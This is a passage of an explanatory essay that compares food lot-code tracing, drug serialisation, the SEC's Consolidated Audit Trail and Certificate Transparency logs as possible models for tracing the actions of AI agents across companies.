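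A company must record certain information, called key data elements, at each event. For a shipment, these include the lot code, the product, the quantity, the date, where the food came from and where it is going. The sender must give this information to the recipient, which keeps a corresponding record. Anyone with both records can check whether they match.

A traceability lot code identifies a batch of food only within the records of the place that assigned it. Two packers could both use the code 118, so the rule requires companies to pass on the code's source as well, and the two together work as a join key. An investigator can also use the source to find out whom to ask, which isn't possible with a W3C trace-id alone, even though the trace-id is practically unique.

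Companies assign a code when they first pack a crop, receive fish from a vessel or transform a food. They generally aren't allowed to assign a new one when they only store or ship the food. W3C's standard, by contrast, lets any company restart a trace.

### One lot from farm to shop

Suppose a farm's lettuce ends up in bagged salad:

| Company | What it does | Lot code | Link it records |
|---|---|---|---|
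| Farm | Harvests lettuce from Field 6 | None yet | Gives the packer the farm, field, date and quantity |
| Packer | Packs 500 cases | Assigns P118 | P118 came from Field 6 |
| Salad maker | Mixes 300 cases of P118 with 200 cases of Q52, from another packer | Assigns S906 | S906 contains P118 and Q52, with the quantity of each |
| Distributor | Stores and delivers the bags | Keeps S906 | S906 came from the salad maker and went to the shop |
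| Shop | Sells the bags | Keeps S906 | S906 came from the distributor; the salad maker assigned the code |

If the shop's customers fall ill, the FDA can go straight from the shop to the salad maker, because the shop's record states where S906 was assigned. The salad maker's records identify the two packers, and the packers' records identify the fields. The number of steps depends on how often companies have transformed the food, so four more distributors reselling it would not add a step.

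S906 alone does not show whether P118 or Q52 was contaminated. A second group of patients could help. If they ate a salad made from P118 and R31, the two salads have one lot in common:

{P118, Q52} ∩ {P118, R31} = {P118}

P118 is then the likely source, provided both groups fell ill from the same contamination. If the packer discovers a problem with P118, the salad maker can also trace the codes forward to find out which bags contain it.

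Companies must give the FDA their records within 24 hours of a request, or within a reasonable time that the FDA has agreed to. In an outbreak, most must supply the data in a sortable spreadsheet. Companies must also explain any internal codes and abbreviations, and such explanations would be just as useful for logs from AI systems. They must keep the records for two years, four times the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs.

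The rule exempts transport companies and some small farms and restaurants. It also does not require the shop to record who bought the salad.

#### Keeping a supplier's name from a customer

A distributor may not want to pass on the source of a lot code, because a shop that learns who makes the salad could buy from the salad maker directly. The rule lets companies send a "source reference" instead of the name and address, such as the salad maker's FDA registration number or a web address that gives the FDA the salad maker's location. If the public can't look up the number or open the web page, the FDA can identify the salad maker but the shop can't.

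The protection is limited because the product description must include any brand name. It would work better for the records company in the hiring example, which may not want the court-data service to know who its customers are. The records company could send the service a reference that only an authorized investigator could look up.

### Why the FDA does not yet enforce the rule

Companies originally had until 20 January 2026 to comply. FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* explains that the agency proposed moving the date to 20 July 2028, and that Congress then told it not to enforce the rule before that date.

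The new date may depend on Congress, because the ban on enforcement is in Section 780 of a 2026 funding law. Current stopgap funding expires on 11 December 2026, and the next funding law may or may not repeat the section. *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* (Marler, 2026) says the FDA had already changed the rule's date by regulation, but the FDA describes the change only as a proposal.

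FDA's *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (2025) explains the delay. Very few companies expected to be ready by January 2026. Companies did not routinely keep or share some of the required data, and many had data systems that could not work together. Distributors had trouble getting lot codes from suppliers and passing them to shops at a reasonable cost. Even well-prepared companies depended on others for accurate data.

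The FDA rejected a phased start because one company that fails to pass on its data can break the chain for everyone after it. By the agency's central estimates, the delay saves companies about $73 million a year but gives up about $112 million a year in benefits, at a 7% discount rate. The estimates range from $5 million to $308 million for the savings and from $8 million to $322 million for the lost benefits. The FDA also doubted that the rule would work well if many companies could not comply, so the benefits of keeping the original date may have been smaller in practice.

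#### Should a range of codes be enough?

Congress also told the FDA to look for more flexible ways to track lots. The hardest place to do so is the distribution center, where a pallet may hold several lots and workers mix them further as they fill orders. Some companies say they would have to scan every case. FDA's *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement* discusses two alternatives:

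- The distribution center could list every code that might reasonably be in a shipment.
- It could work out the likely codes from its stock records, then list others that might also be present. For example, it could report ten boxes each of lots 5, 6 and 7, and add that lots 4 and 8 are possible.

Marler, a lawyer who represents outbreak victims, strongly opposes such flexibility. He says only the lot code makes tracing faster and calls the rest of the rule paperwork. But a short range of codes would still be useful if it always included the right one. The FDA would know where to go next if all the codes came from one salad maker, but investigators would have to follow up each maker if the codes came from several. The FDA has asked companies whether they could limit a range to one source.

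Another advantage of the second alternative is that it separates likely codes from merely possible ones. Wu and colleagues' program for AI agents' logs labels its links similarly.

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), companies at an FDA meeting in June 2026 broadly supported the rule's aims, but many wanted help with mixed lots and with cases that distributors open to sell individual items. The FDA is also considering more exemptions. Beach (2026) reports in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that the agency plans to exempt certain restaurants and other small food businesses with annual revenue between $250,000 and $1 million. Restaurants below $250,000 are already exempt. The FDA generally has to begin investigations at the retail end, so the new exemption could mean that more of them start without a lot code.

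### The lettuce outbreak of 2026

In the summer of 2026, an outbreak of the intestinal parasite *Cyclospora* sickened at least 12,883 people in 21 US states, according to *Where People Got Sick* (2026), a page from the US public health agency CDC. Investigators linked the outbreak to iceberg lettuce from the processor Taylor Farms de Mexico. Most illnesses began before the company recalled the lettuce on 17 July.

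The FDA named the supplier on 17 July, but it is hard to say how long the tracing took. Outbreak Database's *2026 Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Infections Associated with Lettuce* (2026) dates the first illness to 14 June, 33 days before the announcement. An earlier count, reported by Food Safety Magazine (2026), put it on 13 May, 65 days before. Both intervals include steps that lot codes cannot shorten, namely patients seeing a doctor and getting tested, and officials finding out what they had eaten.

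Marler, whose firm represents many of the patients, writes that the tracing took weeks. He blames much of that time on records between the packer and the restaurants that "likely" lacked a matching lot code. This is plausible, but he has an interest in the outcome. Because the FDA was not enforcing the rule, we can't tell from this outbreak how much time the rule would have saved. The Safe Food Coalition still cited the outbreak when it asked Congress to end the rule's delay (Beach, 2026, *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*).

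The case against the lettuce depended at first on interviews and supply records because laboratory evidence was lacking. The FDA had withdrawn a false-positive test, and there was still no confirmed positive product sample on 19 July, according to CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026).

Taylor Farms de Mexico said the FDA's tracing pointed to one independent farm that grew less than 1% of the US iceberg supply. The company still withdrew all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico. Precise tracing makes a smaller recall possible, but a company may prefer a larger one for safety.

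### Serial numbers on medicines

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires manufacturers to give each package of most prescription drugs its own serial number, alongside a product code, a lot number and an expiry date. The serial number lets an investigator tell apart two packages from the same lot.

At each sale, the seller sends the buyer an electronic record that includes these numbers and the names of both companies. When authorities investigate a recall or a suspect drug, manufacturers and wholesalers normally have one business day to answer a tracing request, and pharmacies have two. Companies must keep the records for six years.

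Sellers generally also had to pass on a history of the drug's earlier sales until the Act ended this requirement in November 2023. Each company now holds the records of its own purchases and sales, so investigators have to go from company to company, using the serial number to make sure each one looks for the same pack.

Electronic exchange at package level was due to start in November 2023, ten years after the law passed. The FDA first held off enforcement for a year. It then gave more time to companies that had tried to connect their systems but still had trouble exchanging data:

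| Type of company | FDA exemption ran until |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2025 |
| Small pharmacies | 27 November 2026 |

These delays suggest that agreeing on an identifier was easier than getting thousands of companies to exchange it reliably, but they don't show how often the exchanged data was wrong. The exemptions end in the order that drugs move through the supply chain, so a wholesaler's suppliers should already be sending data when its exemption ends. The FDA decided against a phased start for food partly because food supply chains are too varied to divide into clear stages.

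#### The EU's central check

The EU uses a central system to check whether a medicine is genuine. Since February 2019, manufacturers have had to upload the serial numbers of most prescription medicines to a network of European and national databases. A pharmacist scans the pack before giving it to a patient, and the system checks the number and marks it as used. If a counterfeiter has copied the number onto another pack, scanning the second pack raises an alert.

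Wholesalers have to scan only some packs, such as those that customers return, so the system doesn't record every handover and can't reconstruct a pack's full route. But a pharmacist who checks a pack gets an answer within moments, without needing any wholesaler's records.

Such a check would probably not have protected the job applicant, because the conviction was real. A central register could have helped only if someone had already noticed the mistake and marked the search result as withdrawn.

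### Giving the conviction a lot code

Suppose the four hiring companies had to follow the food rule. Each would assign a code to what it produced and list what went into it:

| Company | What it produces | New code | Inputs it lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-data service | Court record | C3310 | The court's own file |
| Records company | Search result | R5530 | C3310 and the search request |
| Screening company | Ranking | S812 | R5530 and the applicant's file |
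| Employer | Rejection | E47 | S812 |

An investigator could follow the codes from the rejection back to the court record. The trail would include every company, because each one transforms what it receives. A gateway that only relayed messages would have to keep the existing code, as a food distributor does, and would not add a step to the trail.

The codes would also help show where the error entered. The court record, C3310, correctly describes another person's conviction and should remain, but R5530 wrongly attaches that conviction to the applicant. The records company would have to withdraw R5530 and could then tell every customer that had received it.

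PROV can already describe these links. The food rule would add a duty to record them. Unlike the AI Act, it would clearly cover the records company and the court-data service, whose records can matter even if neither uses AI.

#### What food has that information lacks

A case of food can be in only one place at a time, so if the packer ships 500 cases of P118 and the recipients' records account for only 400, an investigator knows that 100 are unaccounted for. The records company, however, could send R5530 to one customer or to 100 and still have the original, so an investigator couldn't detect a missing recipient by comparing totals. A customer could also make further copies without telling anyone. The company could recall R5530 from the recorded customers, but it could never confirm that the recall had reached every copy.

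Lettuce also takes days to reach a shop, so a reply within 24 hours may still prevent illnesses. But the hiring agent could reject the applicant seconds after receiving the ranking, so tracing would usually come too late to stop that rejection. It could still help reverse the rejection and prevent the next one. AI agents also produce far more events than a lettuce shipment, so companies would have to assign and exchange codes automatically.

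Food companies mostly trade with suppliers they know, and each lot code leads to a physical address. But an AI agent may use a tool server its operator has never dealt with, and that server may pass the request to others. With more companies involved, it is more likely that one of them drops the code. The FDA considered this risk serious enough to delay the food rule for everyone.

#### Can a model list its ingredients?

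The salad maker mixed two lots, but a language model's answer may depend on thousands of documents in its input and on far more in its training data. The screening company could give each item in the model's input a code and list them all, but the list wouldn't show which items the model used.

Comparing cases would also work less well for AI rankings than for salads. Investigators could identify lot P118 because it was the only lot the two salads shared. All of the screening AI's rankings would share the same model and standing instructions, and perhaps many of the same documents. If several applicants received wrong rankings, any of these could be the cause. Comparing cases could still identify an unusual input that the wrong rankings shared, such as a search result from one records company.

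The food rule largely exempts raw commodities that companies combine from different farms before processing, apart from most fruit and vegetables. Many companies that handle these commodities only have to keep the records required by older rules, which identify the previous source and the next recipient. Training data is also combined from many sources, so a practical rule for AI could require codes for the documents and tool results used in one task, but only a version number for the model.

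#### Proposals for AI

No government appears to have proposed a version of the food rule for AI agents, but researchers have proposed parts of one. The log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* would serve as a handover record, and the entries in *MAP-Graph*'s shared memory as lists of ingredients. Neither design would give a regulator the power to make every company hand over its records within 24 hours.

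## How US regulators follow a stock order through competing firms

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within an hour. Much of the trading came from programs that competing firms ran independently. Each program read the prices and trading volumes that everyone's orders had produced, then sent its own orders, without calling the other programs. The market was therefore a shared environment, like OpenAI's package server.

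The official report, by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator CFTC, describes how one program sped up its sale of 75,000 futures contracts based on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. For instance, if volume rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the first program's target would rise from 900 to 2,700, even if the extra trades were the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

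The regulators published this report nearly five months after the crash. Some of that time went into analysis, but regulators also had no readily available consolidated order data during the crash, according to Gensler (2023), who wrote as the SEC's chair. Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed Rule 613, which would make competing firms send their records to one archive.

### From separate records to one archive

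For decades, regulators had asked brokers for trading records through questionnaires called "blue sheets", which became electronic in the late 1980s. Blue sheets cover only completed trades. To detect spoofing, in which a trader places orders to move the price and then cancels them, investigators also need records of the cancelled orders.

Some markets kept fuller records, but combining them was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Investigators could not link some sources accurately because their records shared no field specific enough to match them.

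The SEC's Rule 613, adopted in July 2012, required the stock exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), an archive of orders in US stocks and options. Exchanges and brokers must report to it for every trading day, whereas food companies hand over their records only when the FDA asks. A FINRA subsidiary, FINRA CAT, runs the archive, and both the SEC and the exchanges' regulatory staff can search it.

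The SEC approved the exchanges' plan for the CAT in November 2016. The exchanges reported that it was fully in place in July 2024, 12 years after the SEC adopted the rule.

### One order through two brokers and an exchange

A firm must report when it receives or creates an order, sends it to another firm, changes it, cancels it or executes it. When one firm passes an order to another, both have to report the handover. Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 500 shares, and Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. In simplified form, the archive would receive these reports:

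| Time | Reporting firm | Event | Firm's own order number | Handover number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.000 | Broker A | Receives the customer's order | A17 | None |
| 10:00:00.020 | Broker A | Sends the order to Broker B | A17 | H40 |
| 10:00:00.025 | Broker B | Receives the order from Broker A | B88 | H40 |
| 10:00:00.060 | Broker B | Sends the order to the exchange | B88 | H91 |
| 10:00:00.061 | Exchange | Receives the order from Broker B | X305 | H91 |
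| 10:00:00.062 | Exchange | Executes the order | X305 | None |

FINRA CAT's software joins the reports into a chain. The order numbers connect events within a firm, and the handover numbers connect one firm to the next:

```
A17 ── H40 ── B88 ── H91 ── X305
```

The software then gives all six events the same identifier, called a CAT-Order-ID. A regulator who starts with the trade can work back to Broker A's customer without asking either broker for records. The method also has to work when a broker splits an order or combines several customers' orders into one.

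Broker B sends the order on under a new number, much as the records company in the hiring example could restart a web trace. But Broker B has to report both the old and the new number, so regulators can still follow the order.

#### One wrong number

Suppose Broker B reports the first handover as H04 instead of H40. The chain now falls into two parts:

```
A17 ── H40 ── ?
? ── H04 ── B88 ── H91 ── X305
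```

Broker A has reported sending the order and Broker B has reported receiving it, but the two reports don't match. A regulator can still see the trade and Broker B's part in it, but not the customer behind it. Neither broker is likely to notice the mistake from its own reports, because each set is internally consistent.

The SEC sets out a daily timetable for finding and correcting such errors:

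| Deadline (US Eastern Time) | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 after the trade, 8 a.m. | Firms submit their reports |
| Day 1, noon | FINRA CAT completes its first checks and tells firms about errors |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators get the raw data |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Firms resubmit corrected reports |
| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators get the corrected and linked data |

Checking each report on its own could catch an empty field, but H04 looks like any other number. The software finds the error only when it tries to match the two brokers' reports. Broker B can then look up Broker A's original message and correct the number.

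This check can miss some errors. If Broker A sent two identical orders for different customers and Broker B swapped their handover numbers, both firms' reports would still match. The archive would then link each customer to the other's trade, and nobody would receive an error message.

Some trading firms want the SEC to stop requiring brokers to report the orders they send to exchanges, because the exchanges report the same orders. This would save money, but FINRA CAT could no longer compare the broker's report of each handover with the exchange's. The SEC has asked the industry whether relying on one side's reports would make the data less accurate.

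### What the clocks can settle

The SEC proposed new clock rules in November 2026. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time. Clocks used only to time manual orders and the allocation of completed trades could be off by up to one second. Firms would also have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep records of the checks for at least three years.

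Two clocks that each meet the 50-millisecond limit can differ by 100 milliseconds, which is longer than the example order's whole journey. If Broker B's clock were 50 milliseconds slow, Broker B would record receiving the order at 09:59:59.975, before the customer had placed it. The shared handover number would still give the right sequence, because Broker A must have sent the order before Broker B received it.

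Orders from unconnected firms do not share such a number. If their recorded times are less than 100 milliseconds apart, a regulator may be unable to tell which order came first, and therefore whether one firm's program could have reacted to the other's order. Tighter limits on clock error would help, but even perfect clocks would not show that the program did react.

Brokers and exchanges also use different reporting days. A broker's day runs from 4:15 p.m. to 4:15 p.m., while an exchange's runs from midnight to midnight. An order that a broker sends to an exchange at 5 p.m. on Monday therefore falls in the broker's Tuesday and the exchange's Monday. The two reports of that handover are due a day apart, and software that looked for matches only within one date would fail to link them.

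### The size of the archive

Under the 2016 plan, the CAT was expected to process about 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. Options contributed to the growth. SEC staff counted a median of 8.8 billion options quotes a day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025.

At this scale, one wrong event in 100,000 would mean about six million errors a day. The 2016 plan set an initial maximum error rate of 5% for firms' reports, and in April 2026 the SEC asked the industry what rate, if any, it should require of the CAT.

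The SEC estimated in 2016 that the archive would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After the SEC relaxed some requirements, including the deadlines for linking orders, the exchanges set a budget of about $156 million for 2026. They may now delete the quotes of options market makers (firms that continually offer to buy and sell) after six months and all other data after three years.

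The 2026 budget is about one dollar per million events at the 2024 volume. This excludes what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their own reports, which could be substantial.

### What the archive knows about investors

The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the archive. The American Securities Association, a trade group, has called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports the association's view that the system exposed Americans to warrantless government surveillance and to hackers working for foreign states.

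The SEC has responded by removing personal data in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | The SEC exempted the exchanges from collecting individuals' social security numbers, birth dates and account numbers |
| February 2025 | It extended the exemption to the names, addresses and birth years of individuals in the US |
| January 2026 | It made these exemptions permanent, added foreign individuals and companies, and let the exchanges delete customer data they already held |

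The archive can still connect one person's orders at different brokers. A broker converts the customer's social security or taxpayer number into a code and sends only the code to an isolated part of the CAT. Software there converts the code into a CAT Customer ID, which is the same at every broker the customer uses. Regulators who need the person's name have to ask a broker for it.

The method works less well for foreign customers, who may get several customer IDs if they give different brokers different government identity documents. A regulator could then miss part of a customer's trading.

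Removing the names makes data theft less harmful, but it only partly addresses the objection about surveillance. The archive still groups a person's orders under one number, and a regulator can learn that person's name by asking one broker. The exchanges have asked for comments on dropping customer IDs altogether. The New York Stock Exchange said its exchanges need the IDs for their regulatory work, and industry groups feared that without them, regulators would send brokers more requests for information.

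In July 2026 critics began citing a leak of SEC case files, which the agency's inspector general was investigating. The American Securities Association said the leak proved that personal data was at continuing risk, according to *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (Randall, 2026). The leak does not show that the CAT is insecure, but it does matter for the SEC's later proposal to run the archive itself.

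### Who pays for it and who controls it

Opponents also dispute whether the SEC has the authority to require such an archive. The SEC says sections 11A and 17 of the Securities Exchange Act give it that authority. A class action in Texas challenges this, but in February 2026 the court agreed to keep the case on hold until 15 July.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the SEC's 2023 decision on how exchanges and brokers should share the archive's costs, and sent the matter back to the SEC. The exchanges kept the archive running with money they had already collected.

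In March 2026 the SEC approved a new funding arrangement for the CAT. The exchanges and FINRA pay a third, brokers for buyers pay a third, and brokers for sellers pay a third. The exchanges may not create a new fee that passes their third directly to brokers, and they can't bill brokers for the CAT after March 2028. Opponents challenged the arrangement in the Eleventh Circuit the same month.

Control of the CAT has been as contentious as its cost. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, and FINRA complained in 2025 that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers have no vote, even though they have to report to the CAT and pay toward it.

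On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take over the archive, using money from Congress. Firms would report substantially the same data, but to the SEC or a body it chose. According to Legis1, earlier supporters of funding from Congress included FINRA, the exchange companies Nasdaq and Cboe, and the trading firm Citadel. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

### What the archive still misses

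The CAT covers stocks and options but not futures, and the official report placed the start of the 2010 crash in the futures market. If the same crash happened today, the CAT would show how stock orders changed as prices fell, but not the futures orders that came first. Investigators would have to get the futures orders separately and match them to the stock orders by time.

The CAT also leaves out some spoken offers on exchange trading floors until at least July 2030. The exchanges and brokers had objected to the cost of recording them.

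A larger gap is that the archive does not record why an order was placed. It would show that a program sold faster as volume rose, but the instruction to sell 9% of recent volume is in the program's settings, which firms do not report. Without those settings, a regulator might not be able to tell such a program from one reacting to falling prices, because prices and volume were changing together.

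A write-read graph would not solve this. Trading firms receive the same public price feeds, so almost every order would have an edge to almost every program that traded afterwards. The CAT stores public price data, and regulators can look up the prices at a given moment. The SEC originally required the CAT to link this data to orders but later dropped the requirement. Even with the link, a regulator would know only which prices a program could have read.

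### A similar archive for AI agents

In the hiring example, the screening company would report sending search 5530, and the records company would report receiving it. The records company would also report the number of its own query to the court-data service. The archive's operator could then join all four companies' records without any of them passing on the employer's identifier. This would keep the court-data service from learning who its customer's customers were, which a shared trace-id might reveal, but the archive's operator would still learn it.

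The companies would need to agree on which actions to report and in what form. A stock order fits into a limited set of fields, but an agent can call almost any tool. Reporting every step would be unnecessary if investigators mainly cared about payments, deleted files or decisions about people. Even in stock trading, FINRA CAT accepts several data formats, and SEC staff say having to convert them makes the data harder to process and interpret.

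The contents of the calls are a bigger privacy problem than the order data in the CAT, since a call could include an applicant's criminal record. The archive could store only identifiers, times and types of action, while the companies kept the contents. Investigators would request the contents of particular calls, as securities regulators now request names. This would work only if the companies had to keep the contents for as long as the archive kept its entries.

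Missing reports would be harder to interpret for AI systems than for stock orders. Stock orders reach US exchanges through registered brokers, so when only one side reports a handover, someone has usually made a mistake. Anyone can run an agent or a tool server, so an unmatched report might mean only that the other party does not take part in reporting. Under such a system, the OpenAI agents' requests to Hugging Face in July 2026 would have had no matching report, but the same would have been true of a great many requests from ordinary users.

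Tracing agents that influence each other through shared storage would also require a record of reads, which the CAT lacks. Reads are easier to record in a file store than in a market, because the store's owner can log which account opened which file.

The SEC already had authority over the exchanges and brokers when it proposed Rule 613, but the archive still took 14 years to complete. No regulator has comparable authority over every company that runs agents or tool servers, and many calls cross national borders. Payments by agents would be an easier place to start, because regulators already supervise the banks and card companies that handle both sides of each payment.

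## How public certificate logs make tampering visible

Only regulators can search the stock market's Consolidated Audit Trail, so the public can't check whether anyone has altered it. But the web has a shared record that anyone can check. It lists certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as google.com. Websites use them to prove their identity. Organizations called certificate authorities issue certificates, and a browser accepts only those from authorities on its list.

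The record consists of public lists called transparency logs. Their operators may only add entries, and outsiders can check whether existing entries have been changed. The system, called Certificate Transparency (CT), was developed in response to a case in which a certificate authority could not rely on its own records.

### The DigiNotar break-in

In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates in other organizations' names. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a reconstruction of the break-in for the security company Fox-IT, dates the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew of, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. On 28 August someone posted a false certificate for Google's sites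 that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers had used it for weeks to intercept the connections of about 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran.

DigiNotar could not determine which certificates its servers had issued, because it kept most of the logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and investigators found signs of tampering. They could still use suspicious entries as clues, but they could not conclude from a log without such entries that nothing had happened. They identified 531 false certificates, and there may have been more, because they also found serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. Google had no record of the false certificate issued in its name either, because nobody had asked it for permission.

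The break-in prompted the development of CT, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an article by an internet infrastructure company. The system normally works like this:

1. The certificate authority sends a draft of the certificate to a public log.
2. The log returns a signed receipt with the time.
3. The authority puts the receipt in the finished certificate.
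4. The browser checks the receipt when someone visits the site.
5. The owner of the name searches the logs for certificates it did not order.

If browsers rejected certificates that were not in a public log, an intruder at a certificate authority could not use a false google.com certificate without publishing it where Google could find it.

### A tree of eight entries

A log's operator could also alter its records, so outsiders need a way to check them. With a hash chain, they would have to go through every entry. Certificate Transparency (CT) uses a Merkle tree instead, so they need only a few hashes to check the records.

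Suppose a log contains eight certificates, *d*₁ to *d*₈. Under the rules that Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out, the operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until only one value, the root, is left. *H* is the hash function:

- *h*₁ = *H*(0, *d*₁), and likewise for the other seven certificates
- *h*₁₂ = *H*(1, *h*₁, *h*₂), and likewise for the other three pairs
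- *h*₁₋₄ = *H*(1, *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄) and *h*₅₋₈ = *H*(1, *h*₅₆, *h*₇₈)
- root = *H*(1, *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₈)

```
                     root
               /              \
          h1-4                  h5-8
         /    \                /    \
      h12      h34          h56      h78
      / \      / \          / \      / \
    h1   h2  h3   h4      h5   h6  h7   h8
```

The 0 or 1 at the start shows whether the input is a certificate or a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off one as the other. The operator signs and publishes the root, which changes if any certificate changes.

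#### Checking that an entry is in the log

To prove that *d*₆ is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: *h*₅, *h*₇₈ and *h*₁₋₄. Anyone who has the certificate and the signed root can then check this inclusion proof:

1. Hash *d*₆ to get *h*₆.
2. Combine *h*₅ and *h*₆ to get *h*₅₆.
3. Combine *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈ to get *h*₅₋₈.
4. Combine *h*₁₋₄ and *h*₅₋₈, and compare the result with the signed root.

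If the two match, *d*₆ is in the tree, because it is practically impossible to find hashes that would produce the same root for a certificate outside the tree.

The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles. For a log of eight entries, the proof contains log₂ 8 = 3 hashes, and for a billion entries it contains about 30. With the hash function SHA-256, each hash takes 32 bytes, so the proof for a billion entries is about 960 bytes. A list of all the entries' hashes would take 32 gigabytes.

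#### Checking that the log has only grown

Suppose an outsider saved the root, *H*(1, *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₆), when the log had six entries. After the log has grown to eight entries, the operator can supply a consistency proof made up of *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈. The outsider uses the first two to recompute the old root and all three to compute the new one. If the results match the saved root and the log's current root, the first six entries are unchanged.

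If the operator had secretly replaced *d*₃, the value of *h*₁₋₄ would have changed, and neither the old value nor the new one would produce both the old root and the new root. For a billion entries, the proof needs at most 31 hashes.

An intruder who controlled the log's server could rebuild the whole tree, but could not make it consistent with a root that someone else had saved.

### Two histories of the same log

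An operator could cheat by keeping two trees that start with the same six entries. In the tree that Google sees, *d*₈ is an ordinary certificate, and in the tree that the victims see, it is a false one for google.com. Each tree would pass both kinds of check, and only someone who compared the two roots would notice. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party.

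Witnesses are outside parties that guard against such split views. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* explains that a witness signs a log's new root only after verifying that it is consistent with the roots the witness signed before. Once a witness has signed the eight-entry root that Google saw, it will not sign a different eight-entry root. If the victims' software accepts only roots with a witness's signature, the operator can't use the second tree.

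The operator could still try to show different trees to different witnesses. Suppose users' software requires signatures from three of five witnesses. Two trees would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would not do. If the software required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both.

Valsorda, who proposed the newer format for certificate logs, notes that other recent logs protect against split views better than CT does. One example is Google's log of the published versions of code modules for the programming language Go. The software that people use with these logs also checks inclusion proofs, whereas browsers check only receipts. For certificates, Chrome relies partly on receipts from more than one log operator. Google also runs its own checks that logs are, in the words of Chrome's log rules, "append-only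 and consistent from every point of view".

### Why certificate authorities take part

A certificate authority has little to gain from publishing its own mistakes, but it can't sell certificates that browsers reject. Chrome requires receipts from two logs for a certificate lasting up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Issuing an unlogged certificate doesn't breach Chrome's rules, but the certificate won't work in Chrome.

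Since 15 June 2026, Chrome (2026) has required the certificate authorities on its list to log the draft of every website certificate before issuing the certificate. DigiCert (2026), a large certificate authority, announced that it would log even its test certificates from 1 June.

By design, a copy of Chrome stops requiring receipts if it has had no new list of approved logs for 70 days. Otherwise, out-of-date browsers might reject good certificates because they did not recognize newer logs.

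#### A false certificate in plain sight

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission from Cloudflare, which uses that address for a service that looks up the network addresses of websites. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them.

Fina had submitted the certificates to public logs, but more than 18 months passed before anyone publicly reported the problem, on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Two days later, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed several of the certificates, three of which were still valid. Cloudflare opened an investigation that day, and Fina had revoked all the certificates by the next morning.

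Cloudflare sells certificate monitoring to its customers but missed certificates for its own address. Its system did not send alerts for numerical addresses. It also produced too many alerts for staff to review by hand, so Cloudflare had not turned it on for all its domains. Staff then misjudged two private reports from outsiders before acting on a public one.

The log worked here, but the failure was in reading it. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes checking that a log works properly from checking that its entries are safe to rely on, and warns that people easily forget some of these checks. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky, because most programs that use its lookup service do not require receipts, so the certificates would have worked without being logged. Chrome's new rule would not have helped, because Fina is not on Chrome's list.

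#### Logs that went wrong

Outsiders also watch the logs themselves. In July 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) reported that part of a new Cloudflare log was missing. Chrome's team credited Andrew Ayer with the discovery, and Cloudflare withdrew its request for Chrome to accept the log. The same month, Chrome retired a DigiCert log that had unrecoverable errors, according to *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025).

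Certificates carry several receipts, so they can keep working after one log is lost. Chrome still counts receipts that a log issued before its retirement, as long as at least one other receipt comes from a log that Chrome currently accepts.

### Cheaper logs

Logs became difficult to monitor as they grew. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, writes that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013, when the first CT specification came out. Its logs ran on databases, and each six-month section held 7 to 10 terabytes. The cloud bill was approaching seven figures a year. Downloading a whole log could overload it, so operators limited download speeds, which slowed the search for false certificates.

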